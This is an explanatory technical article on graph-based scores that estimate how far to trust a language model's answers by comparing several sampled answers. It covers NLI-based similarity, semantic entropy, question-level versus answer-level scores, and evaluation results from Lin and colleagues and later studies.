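# Graph-based measures of disagreement among a language model's sampled answers

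## Asking a model the same question several times

Graph-based measures of disagreement are scores that estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. A user asks the model the same question several times, compares the answers in pairs, and treats each answer as a node in a graph, where a strong edge joins two answers that mean nearly the same thing. The model probably has a settled answer if strong edges connect the whole graph, and may well be guessing if the graph splits into groups with only weak edges between them. Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed most of these scores in *Generating with Confidence* (2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024), and tested them together with a simpler score from earlier work, which counts the different meanings among the answers.

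A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is why the answers differ. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every answer is the same and all the scores become useless, as Lin and colleagues point out.

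With the randomness switched on, a model that has learned a fact tends to keep repeating it, while one that has not may come up with something new on each attempt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, though the instructions are identical. They call wrong answers of this arbitrary kind confabulations. (A model that makes the same mistake every time leaves no such trace.)

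### The model's own probabilities

All this sampling can look like a detour. The model has already computed a probability for each token it wrote, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Here x is the question and s₁, s₂, s₃ are the tokens of the answer s. One could use that number as the measure of trust.

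One reason to ask a model the same question several times is that users often cannot get its token probabilities or internal states. Researchers call methods that need these white-box, and methods that use only the text a model returns black-box. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, sorts 19 of them into these two groups. Only five are black-box, and four of those are the graph-based scores.

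Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has white-box access, but customers of the large commercial models mostly do not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that its OpenAI-style interface to Claude ignores the log-probability fields. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had done so. The reply was that this is intended for all the 3.X models. Providers can also add access later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments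 but did by the time they published.

Developers can still sample several answers under these restrictions, but less conveniently. According to OpenAI's guide, the temperature setting is unavailable under the same conditions, so a developer must accept the provider's choice of randomness. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns exactly one answer per request, so five answers take five requests.

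The other reason would apply even with full access. Token probabilities measure how likely a particular string of words is, but many strings can express the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate this in *Semantic Uncertainty* with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 (with natural logarithms), the same as if the answers were Paris, Rome and London. Combining the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

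Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one, so a full sentence usually has a far lower probability than a one-word reply with the same content.

### Draw, compare, reduce

Lin and colleagues set out a procedure in three steps, which *LM-Polygraph* also follows:

1. Draw m answers from the model for a question x.
2. Compare every pair of answers and enter their similarity, a number between 0 and 1, in an m-by-m table.
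3. Reduce the table to a score, either an uncertainty score U(x) for the question as a whole or a confidence score C(x, s) for one particular answer s.

The number of answers varies by study. Lin and colleagues mostly drew 20, and Farquhar and colleagues drew 10. Wang and Zhang (2026) used five, at temperature 1.0, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

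Lin and colleagues' paper includes the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" A model asked this question five times might give the answers below. The similarity values are illustrative.

| | Olympia | Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece | It was Olympia | Greece | Corinth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olympia** | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| **Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece** | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
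| **It was Olympia** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| **Greece** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **Corinth** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |

This table is the similarity matrix, W. It is symmetric, and it has 1s on the diagonal because every answer agrees with itself. As a graph, it has five dots, one for each answer, and the line between each pair is as thick as their similarity. Thick lines join the three Olympia answers to each other, lines of medium thickness join "Greece" to those three, and only thin lines join "Corinth" to the rest.

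The graph scores differ in how they turn the graph into a number. A very simple method is to average all 25 entries and subtract the result from 1. The entries here sum to 13.8, which gives 1 − 13.8/25, or about 0.45. Five identical answers would give 0, and five answers with nothing in common would give 0.8 rather than 1, because the five diagonal entries are always 1.

### The NLI model

In the better-performing versions of these scores, a second, much smaller language model fills in the table. It is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it, or being neutral towards it. The model produces a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the three exponentials. For example, raw scores of 3,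 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Kuhn and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used DeBERTa-large, which its developers had already fine-tuned for this task. Both groups gave the model the question along with each answer, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but means "The capital of France is Paris" when it follows "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues tested how well the model identified answers with the same meaning, using 300 answers that they had labelled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage of text.

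Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Olympia" arguably entails "Greece", since Olympia is in Greece, but "Greece" does not entail "Olympia". Lin and colleagues therefore run the NLI model on each pair twice, once in each direction, and average the two results to get a single entry for the table.

Lin and colleagues argue that a method that reads the probabilities of an NLI model is still black-box, because the restriction applies to the model under test. That model normally outputs text, while an NLI model normally outputs probabilities. Anyone can run an NLI model, and it does not have to be able to answer the question. It also adds little time. Twenty different answers form 380 ordered pairs, which took about 0.8 seconds to process on their hardware, compared with 2 to 11 seconds to generate the answers with the open models they tested.

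### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues developed further, is a close alternative to the graph scores. It uses the same sampled answers and often the same NLI model. It groups the answers by meaning and then computes the entropy over the groups.

Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The algorithm goes through the answers in turn and compares each one with a single member of every existing group. If the entailment holds both ways, the answer joins that group, and if no group fits, it starts a new one. Checking one member is enough provided that sameness of meaning carries over from pair to pair, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The score is

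SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the groups c and p(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls in group c.

There are two ways to estimate that probability. The likelihood-weighted version, which is white-box, adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues first average each answer's log-probability over its tokens, because long answers would otherwise get almost no weight. The discrete version uses each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability. It needs only the answers' text, so Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4.

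In the Zeus example, strict two-way entailment leaves three groups: the three Olympia answers, "Greece" and "Corinth". Their shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a discrete semantic entropy of 0.95. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers were in one group and log 5, about 1.61, if each were in its own. If "Greece" and "Corinth" were overrepresented in the sample, and the token probabilities gave them likelihood weights of only 0.10 and 0.05, the weighted version would fall to 0.52.

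### How researchers test the scores

A good score should be high where the model is wrong and low where it is right, or the reverse for a confidence score. To check this, researchers ask the model questions with known answers and label each response correct or wrong. Because there are too many responses to label by hand, Kuhn and colleagues labeled them by how many words they shared with the reference answer. This rule fails when, for example, the model writes "GCC" and the reference is "the Gulf Cooperation Council".

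Most groups now use another language model to label the answers. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the agreement between answer and reference from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 70 as correct. When they checked samples by hand, they agreed with these labels 98.0% of the time on TriviaQA, 95.9% on Natural Questions (a harder set of factual questions) and 90.9% on CoQA. In one of the failures, the question was when it became law to stand for the US national anthem and the reference answer was a date in 1942, but the judge gave full marks to the reply that no federal law requires it. Lin and colleagues think the judge relied on its own knowledge and largely ignored the reference. Wang and Zhang use a newer judge, GPT-5.1, and have it label each answer correct or incorrect. With labels of this quality, a gap of about a point between two scores is weak evidence of a real difference.

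Once the labels are in, there are several ways to grade a score. Suppose that a model has answered five questions, here in order of their uncertainty scores:

| Question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(x) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Answer | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is ranked as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong answers make six such pairs. The score orders every pair correctly except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

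AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is closer to how someone might use these scores in practice. The curve shows accuracy on the remaining questions as the model refuses to answer the most uncertain question, then the two most uncertain, and so on.

| Questions rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain first | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
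| Wrong answers first (oracle) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Random order, on average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With so few questions, we can approximate the area under the curve by averaging the five accuracies, which gives an AUARC of 0.80. Accuracy dips to 0.67 because D, which was correct, is rejected before C, which was wrong. The oracle row shows the best result possible with any ranking. Farquhar and colleagues use essentially the same measure under the name AURAC.

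An AUARC is hard to interpret without those two baselines because it depends heavily on how often the model is right. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a random ranking of GPT-3.5's answers on TriviaQA had an AUARC of 0.87, while a perfect ranking of answers on Natural Questions from OPT, a much weaker model, had only 0.23. The prediction-rejection ratio, which *LM-Polygraph* reports, corrects for this by dividing the score's gain over random order by the oracle's gain. Here that is (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75. A ratio of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The ratio also works with graded measures of quality, which suits tasks such as translation, where an output is rarely just right or wrong.

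All of these measures depend only on the order in which a score ranks the answers, so dividing every U(x) in the example by a hundred changes nothing. They don't measure calibration, which is whether answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Wang and Zhang test for that as well, but the raw graph scores are not probabilities of being correct. To read them that way, one first has to rescale them on questions with known answers.

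## Uncertainty about a question and confidence in one answer

The last step of the procedure produces either an uncertainty score U(x) or a confidence score C(x, s). U(x) describes the whole distribution of answers that a model might give to a question x, so it has one value per question. C(x, s) is not simply the opposite of U(x), because it describes how one answer s relates to that distribution, and each different answer to a question has its own score.

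Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution. Suppose a model's prediction of tomorrow's temperature has a mean μ of 20 degrees and a standard deviation σ of 3. The variance, σ² = 9, measures the uncertainty. For a particular prediction y, one can use the negative z-score, −|y − μ|/σ, which counts how many standard deviations y lies from the mean and puts a minus sign in front. A prediction of 20 degrees scores 0 and a prediction of 26 scores −2, while the variance is 9 in both cases. (The negative z-score would be a poor way to compare different questions, because a prediction at the mean scores 0 however wide the distribution is.)

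For text, the usual measure of uncertainty about a question x is the entropy over all possible answers, and the usual measure of confidence in one answer s is its probability p(s | x). Entropy is the average of −log p(s | x), so with these measures, the uncertainty about a question is the average lack of confidence in its answers.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and answers "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once. For simplicity, let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. The Deg confidence of an answer is then the share of the ten answers that agree with it, including itself. The Deg uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average of the ten confidences. The table compares this case with two others.

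| Sampled answers | U(x) | C of the most common answer | C of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 agree, 1 differs | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 against 5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 agree, 4 all differ | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An application that refuses to answer whenever U(x) is above 0.3 would still answer the Paris question. If it chose one of the ten answers at random, it would show the user "Lyon" a tenth of the time, with the same low uncertainty as "Paris". A threshold on C(x, s) would allow it to reject "Lyon".

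The opposite mistake is also possible. U(x) rates the question with six matching answers as more uncertain than the even split, because the other four answers all differ in meaning. But its most common answer has more support, 0.6 against 0.5. The number of meanings (five against two) and the discrete semantic entropy (1.23 against 0.69) rank the two questions the same way as U(x). If agreement is any guide to correctness, a question-level score can therefore mislead even about the most common answer.

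When the answers split evenly, C(x, s) doesn't help to choose between them, and it is sensible to conclude that the model has no settled answer to the question. But an even split doesn't always mean that half of the answers are wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that gives each year five times gets the same similarity matrix, and so the same scores, as a model that gives a right answer five times and a wrong one five times.

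NumSet, EigV and semantic entropy give only an uncertainty score, U(x), because they summarise how many meanings the answers have or how the answers are spread over those meanings. Deg and Ecc also give a confidence score for each answer. Deg uses the answer's similarity to the rest, while Ecc places the answers in a space and uses each one's distance from the centre. Averaging a confidence score over the sampled answers turns it into an uncertainty score. Lin and colleagues do this with P(true), a white-box score for which the model itself judges whether an answer is correct. The average can't be turned back into confidence scores, because it doesn't show which answer differed from the others.

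### Total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The Eagles question is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data, not the model. According to *Confidence over Time* (2026), this uncertainty would persist even with infinite training data and a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which a better model or more training data can reduce. For example, training on more mathematics problems might reduce a model's epistemic uncertainty when it writes proofs. Lin and colleagues set out to measure total uncertainty, which combines both kinds.

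They don't try to separate the parts because they consider doing so complicated and usually unnecessary in practice. They add that if questions are about equally open-ended, ranking them by total uncertainty should still indicate how they rank by epistemic uncertainty. This assumption is reasonable for trivia questions, most of which have one right answer. It is less reasonable for the mix of requests a chatbot receives, where a request for a poem may produce more varied answers than a factual question the model cannot answer.

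Wang and Zhang argue instead that sampling repeatedly from one prompt mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, and that measuring epistemic uncertainty requires varying the prompt or the temperature. The sotorasib question from the previous section does not fit this view well. It has one correct answer, so a model whose answers vary has not learned something properly, and better training could remove the uncertainty. Wang and Zhang are right, though, that repeating one prompt can miss some uncertainty, because a model may answer one wording of a question consistently and give a different answer to another wording.

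### The design of Lin and colleagues' experiment

Lin and colleagues tested whether answer-level scores predict correctness better than question-level ones. They used 7,983 questions from CoQA, 9,960 from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions. The CoQA prompts contained the passage and the earlier turns of the conversation. The prompts for the other two datasets contained no passage, but included one worked example for TriviaQA and five for Natural Questions.

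The models were OPT-13B, LLaMA-13B, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 (version 0301). All four date from 2022 or 2023, so the figures below are evidence about how the scores behave, not about how often a current model contradicts itself.

For each question they drew m = 20 answers with the default settings. The temperature was 1 for every model except LLaMA 2, which ran at 0.6 and also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, a difference that affects the results.

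The experiment used 1,000 random questions from each dataset for tuning and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times with a new random choice. Tuning set a temperature that sharpens or flattens the NLI model's probabilities and a cutoff that determines which eigenvectors Ecc uses. The scores need no training in the usual sense, but in this experiment they benefited from some questions with known answers.

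GPT-3.5 judged its own answers as well as those of the other models. The hand check of its judgements covered 33 answers per model on each dataset, or 99 per dataset, and left out LLaMA 2. With 99 answers, the 90.9% agreement on CoQA has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. Lin and colleagues also dropped the judgements that their software could not read as a number, about 0.7% of the total.

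They then ran two tests. The question-level test ranks questions by U(x) and takes a question's accuracy to be the average over its 20 answers. The answer-level test takes the first answer to every question, ranks these answers by their confidence C(x, s), and computes the AUARC. It repeats this for the second answers and so on, then averages the 20 results.

A score that gives only U(x) must have the same AUARC in both tests. It rejects the questions in the same order each time, so averaging the accuracies before computing the area gives the same result as averaging the areas afterwards. EigV, for instance, gets 85.01 in both tests on TriviaQA with LLaMA. Any change in Deg's AUARC between the tests must therefore come from distinguishing between answers to the same question.

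### What the answer-level scores gained

The table gives the AUARC of Deg in both tests, with entailment probabilities as the similarities. The figures are percentages, so 85.27 is 0.8527 on the previous section's scale. The last column shows how much higher the oracle, or perfect ranking, scores in the answer-level test than in the question-level test.

| Dataset | Model | Deg, U(x) | Deg, C(x, s) | Change | Gap between oracles |
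|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | OPT | 52.06 | 56.11 | +4.05 | 5.96 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA | 85.27 | 88.86 | +3.59 | 4.21 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA 2 | 93.05 | 93.19 | +0.14 | 0.42 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 | 95.00 | 94.94 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| CoQA | OPT | 73.91 | 77.83 | +3.92 | 7.74 |
| CoQA | LLaMA | 81.50 | 84.60 | +3.10 | 5.56 |
| CoQA | LLaMA 2 | 90.18 | 89.75 | −0.43 | 0.63 |
| CoQA | GPT-3.5 | 88.63 | 88.02 | −0.61 | 0.35 |
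| Natural Questions | OPT | 18.43 | 21.30 | +2.87 | 6.37 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA | 41.07 | 46.54 | +5.47 | 10.02 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA 2 | 63.41 | 63.55 | +0.14 | 2.60 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 74.35 | 74.67 | +0.32 | 1.32 |

Deg improved by about 3 to 5 points with OPT and LLaMA but barely changed with LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. The oracles help explain why. An answer-level oracle rejects every wrong answer before any right one. If a share a of the answers is correct, the accuracy after rejecting a share r is a/(1 − r), up to a maximum of 1. The area under that curve is a(1 − ln a), which depends only on the overall accuracy. LLaMA answered 61.18% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and the formula gives 91.24, the same figure Lin and colleagues report.

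A question-level oracle can only match the answer-level oracle if the 20 answers to each question are all right or all wrong. Otherwise it has to keep or reject right and wrong answers together. The gap between the oracles therefore measures how often the same question gets both right and wrong answers, and how much an answer-level score could gain over a perfect question-level one. On TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, the gap is 0.08 points. GPT-3.5 tended to answer a question right every time or wrong every time, so there were almost no differences in correctness within a question that C(x, s) could detect.

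With LLaMA on Natural Questions, Deg gained about half of the 10 points available. On CoQA, Deg did slightly worse at answer level with the two newer models. One possible reason is that the support for a single answer is noisier than the average over all 20 answers, and the noise may outweigh the benefit when there is little to gain.

The AUROC figures show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues used both forms of Deg to judge the same individual answers. With OPT and LLaMA, switching from U(x) to C(x, s) raised the AUROC by 5.6 to 8.1 points. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, for example, it rose from 87.09 to 94.60. With LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, the change ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

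Part of this difference between older and newer models comes from the sampling temperature. When Lin and colleagues lowered LLaMA's temperature from 1 to 0.5, the gap between the oracles on TriviaQA shrank from 4.2 to about 0.5 points. LLaMA 2 ran at 0.6, so its small gaps may be due in large part to that setting. Temperature cannot explain the result for GPT-3.5, which ran at 1 and still rarely mixed right and wrong answers.

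Confidence scores can also be used to choose the best of the sampled answers. A question-level score cannot, because it is the same for all 20 answers. Choosing the answer with the highest Deg confidence raised LLaMA's accuracy from 61.18% to 75.75% on TriviaQA and from 23.63% to 38.59% on Natural Questions. The gains for GPT-3.5 were smaller, from 87.42% to 88.36% on TriviaQA and from 62.72% to 66.05% on Natural Questions, with no gain on CoQA.

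The large gains for LLaMA are less impressive next to its results at temperature 0.5, where an answer taken without selection was correct 74.43% of the time on TriviaQA and 40.72% on Natural Questions. Much of the gain came from undoing the randomness that the higher temperature had added. Selection still helped at 0.5, raising accuracy on TriviaQA to 77.50%.

### Unsettled terminology

Researchers still don't agree on what to call these two quantities. *Confidence over Time* notes that the literature often uses "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, and uses "confidence" only for a specific response. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, define uncertainty as a property of the question, but also include scores for individual answers, which they treat as "single-response proxies" for it. They test all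 46 scores by how well each predicts the quality of one observed response. For a U(x) score, this is the same situation as in the Lyon example.

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) use "uncertainty" both for a question, U(x), and for a question with an answer, U(x, y). They class Kuhn and colleagues' work on semantic entropy as an answer-level method, whereas Lin and colleagues treat semantic entropy as a standard example of a question-level score. Chen and colleagues' own method, Internal Confidence, estimates, before the model generates any text, whether it can answer a question. In Lin and colleagues' terms, this estimate would be uncertainty with the sign reversed.

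What a score is called matters less than which answer it is supposed to judge. Wang and Zhang define U(x) and C(x, y) separately, but convert every method's output into a confidence score to compare them. They use only the question-level forms of Deg and Ecc, so their results for newer models, such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, cannot show whether the answer-level forms would do better. They also note that such methods often take the answer itself from a separate run at low temperature. This makes the Lyon problem less likely, since a nearly deterministic run will usually return the most common answer. A separate run doesn't help with the question that has six matching answers and four scattered ones, because its best answer would still rank below an answer from either half of an even split.

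## Judging whether two answers agree: yes-or-no and graded similarity

Every graph score is computed from the similarity matrix W, so poor judgements of which answers agree distort all of them. Lin and colleagues tried three ways of computing the similarity between two answers. One compares their words, and the other two use different outputs of the same NLI model.

### Three edge weights

The simplest edge weight is word overlap, or Jaccard similarity. It treats each answer as a set of words and divides the number of words that both sets contain by the number that appear in at least one of them:

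J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Olympia" and "It was Olympia" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 0.33. "It was Olympia" and "It was Corinth" share two of four and get 0.50, although they disagree. Lin and colleagues note that the measure ignores word order and misses negation, so "It was Olympia" and "It was not Olympia" get 0.75. It also misses paraphrases. When they asked a model how a man in a story was travelling, its answers included "on foot", "walking" and "with his legs", which mean the same thing but share no words.

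Lin and colleagues turn the NLI model's three probabilities into a similarity a in two ways:

- entailment: a = p(entailment)
- contradiction: a = 1 − p(contradiction)

The three probabilities sum to 1, so the contradiction weight equals p(entailment) + p(neutral). The two weights therefore differ only on neutral pairs, where neither answer entails or contradicts the other. The entailment weight counts these pairs as disagreeing, while the contradiction weight counts them as agreeing.

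The input to the NLI model consists of the question, the first answer, a separator, the question again and the second answer. In the Zeus example, the model compares "What city was Zeus the patron god of? Olympia" with "What city was Zeus the patron god of? Greece". The edge weight is the average of the two directions:

w(i, j) = (a(i, j) + a(j, i)) / 2

The similarity of 0.40 between "Olympia" and "Greece" could be the average of 0.75 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Word overlap needs no averaging, because it is the same in both directions.

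The NLI model makes m(m − 1) comparisons for m different answers, or 20 for five answers and 380 for twenty. Identical answers can share their comparisons, so the model makes fewer when the model under test often repeats its answers. Measuring word overlap doesn't require a second model.

### The temperature of the NLI model

Lin and colleagues divide the NLI model's raw scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax. This temperature is separate from the one used to sample the answers. The table shows the effect of T on the earlier example, with raw scores of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

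| NLI temperature | Entailment weight | Contradiction weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

A very low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the class with the highest raw score, so each directed similarity is close to 0 or 1. At a very high temperature, the entailment weight for every pair of different answers approaches 1/3 and the contradiction weight approaches 2/3, regardless of the answers' content.

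AUROC and AUARC depend only on how a score ranks the questions, but the temperature can change that ranking because each question's score combines many pairs of answers. Suppose, ignoring the contradiction class, that for question A the entailment score is 4 points above the neutral score in half of the pairs and 1 point below it in the other half. For question B, it is 1 point above in every pair. At a temperature of 1, the average entailment weight is 0.63 for A and 0.73 for B, so B looks more consistent. At a temperature of 5, the averages are 0.57 and 0.55, so A looks more consistent.

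Lin and colleagues used their tuning questions to choose among seven temperatures from 0.1 to 7. Someone who has no questions with known answers has to guess the temperature, and may get somewhat worse results than Lin and colleagues report.

### What a threshold discards

A hard similarity replaces the graded value with a yes or a no, and there is more than one way to get it from an NLI model. Strict two-way entailment requires entailment to be the most likely class in both directions. To count meanings, Lin and colleagues use a looser rule that groups two answers if entailment is more likely than contradiction in both directions. Under this rule, a pair with probabilities of 0.06 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction counts as a match, just like a pair with an entailment probability of 0.99.

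The Zeus answers show why a single threshold is awkward. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" clearly agree. "Greece" is compatible with both but less specific, and since the question asks for a city, it is arguably not an answer. The similarity of "Greece" is 0.40 to "Olympia", 0.40 to "It was Olympia" and 0.50 to the full sentence. The table shows how the threshold affects the Deg uncertainty of the five answers, which is 1 minus the average of the 25 entries of W.

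| Similarity | Where "Greece" ends up | Deg, U(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, threshold 0.30 | matches all three Olympia answers | 0.32 |
| Hard, threshold 0.45 | matches only the full sentence | 0.48 |
| Hard, threshold 0.60 | matches nothing | 0.56 |
| Soft | partly matches all three | 0.45 |

With the middle threshold, the answers can't be sorted into groups consistently, because "Greece" matches the full sentence and the full sentence matches "Olympia", but "Greece" doesn't match "Olympia". Soft similarity doesn't need a threshold. "Greece" counts as some support for the Olympia answers, and a small change in one NLI probability changes the score only slightly.

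But soft similarity also has a weakness. An entailment probability of 0.40 is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is that one answer entails the other, not the share of meaning that the two have in common. A middling value can result from partial overlap in meaning, or only from wording that the classifier handles poorly. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), in *CSS*, similarly object that NLI outputs are class probabilities and contain little of the information about meaning that one would want for clustering.

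If the classifier is systematically overconfident or underconfident, the error in every pair affects a soft score, while a hard rule's result changes only when the error pushes a pair across the threshold. For this reason, Agnimo and colleagues describe NumSet, which counts groups of matching answers, as coarse but robust to the NLI model's calibration.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the gain from soft similarity outweighed this weakness. EigV is a continuous version of NumSet, so comparing them is close to comparing soft similarity with hard similarity. On Natural Questions with LLaMA, NumSet had an AUARC of 28.18, and EigV with entailment weights had 40.42. On TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, where there was less room to improve, NumSet had 93.18 and EigV had 95.16.

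### Vague answers and compatible answers

The choice between entailment and contradiction matters most when many pairs are neutral. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about why the plague in Athens was so devastating, where the reference answer is close quarters and poor hygiene. The ten sampled answers include "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle", "because they were" and "because it happened just as farming season began".

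Most of these answers are poor, and they are largely unrelated. But few of them contradict each other, since a plague can have no cure and also arrive in farming season. EigV gave this question a low uncertainty with contradiction weights and a high one with entailment weights.

The choice of weights can have a large effect. Suppose every pair among ten answers has probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The Deg uncertainty is then 0.86 with entailment weights, so the answers look almost completely scattered, but 0.05 with contradiction weights, so they look almost unanimous.

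The problem largely disappears when a question has one short answer. A model asked for the lead singer of the Stylistics gave ten different answers, all wrong, including David McKee, Darius Rucker and Steve Winwood. Only one person can be the lead singer, so different names contradict each other. Measures based on entailment, contradiction and word overlap all indicated high uncertainty.

Entailment weights fail in the opposite situation, where answers are compatible and correct. Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, discuss the question "How many students became heroes?" Two of the sampled answers were "Andrew Willis, Chris Willis, Reece Galea" and "Three students became heroes". The first names the right people and the second gives their number, but the entailment probability between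 them is close to zero.

So entailment weights are safer if a model tends to give irrelevant answers when it doesn't know, and contradiction weights are safer if it tends to give different parts of the truth when it does know.

### The edge weights compared on short answers

Lin and colleagues tested all three edge weights with each of their scores. On Natural Questions with LLaMA, Deg had an AUARC of 41.07 with entailment, 40.17 with word overlap and 37.27 with contradiction. The table shows how much the AUARC of Deg, used as a question-level score, changed when they replaced entailment with either of the other weights. Negative numbers mean entailment was better.

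| Replacement | Dataset | OPT | LLaMA | LLaMA 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | TriviaQA | −1.54 | −0.23 | +0.18 | −0.08 |
| Contradiction | CoQA | −0.99 | −0.64 | −0.47 | +0.07 |
| Contradiction | Natural Questions | −3.35 | −3.80 | −0.34 | +0.86 |
| Word overlap | TriviaQA | −0.57 | −0.98 | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| Word overlap | CoQA | −1.66 | −1.11 | −0.93 | −0.55 |
| Word overlap | Natural Questions | +0.13 | −0.90 | −1.44 | −1.40 |

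Lin and colleagues conclude that entailment consistently performs best, especially on Natural Questions. This is a fair summary for the two older models. For LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, contradiction was ahead in three of the six cases, and the two NLI weights always differed by less than one point.

The answer-level results favour contradiction weights more strongly. When Lin and colleagues used the Deg confidence of each answer to predict whether it was correct, contradiction weights gave the higher AUROC in five of the six cases with these two models, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. This may be because the better models produced fewer irrelevant answers of the "large flock of birds" kind, which are the main weakness of contradiction weights.

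Word overlap is crude, but it was never more than 1.7 points behind entailment, and on Natural Questions with the two older models it beat contradiction by about three points. Answers to factual questions are often a name or a date, and a model that can reliably answer correctly repeats the same words. For someone who can't run an NLI model, word overlap is a reasonable substitute on this kind of question.

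Lin and colleagues also conclude that the choice of similarity matters more than the choice of score, but this holds best for entailment, which seems to give a matrix that works with any of the scores. On Natural Questions with LLaMA, changing the similarity moved Deg by up to 3.8 points, while Deg, EigV and Ecc differed by only 0.7 points when all used entailment. With contradiction, the three scores differed by 3.0 points, and Ecc was the worst at 34.29. On CoQA with LLaMA, switching between scores on contradiction weights made a bigger difference (2.1 points) than switching Deg between similarities (1.1 points).

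### The edge weights compared on longer answers

Agnimo and colleagues reached a different ranking in 2026. Eccentricity with contradiction weights was among the seven estimators with the highest average AUROC, and they recommend contradiction-based graph scores to users who have only the sampled text. They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 from the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

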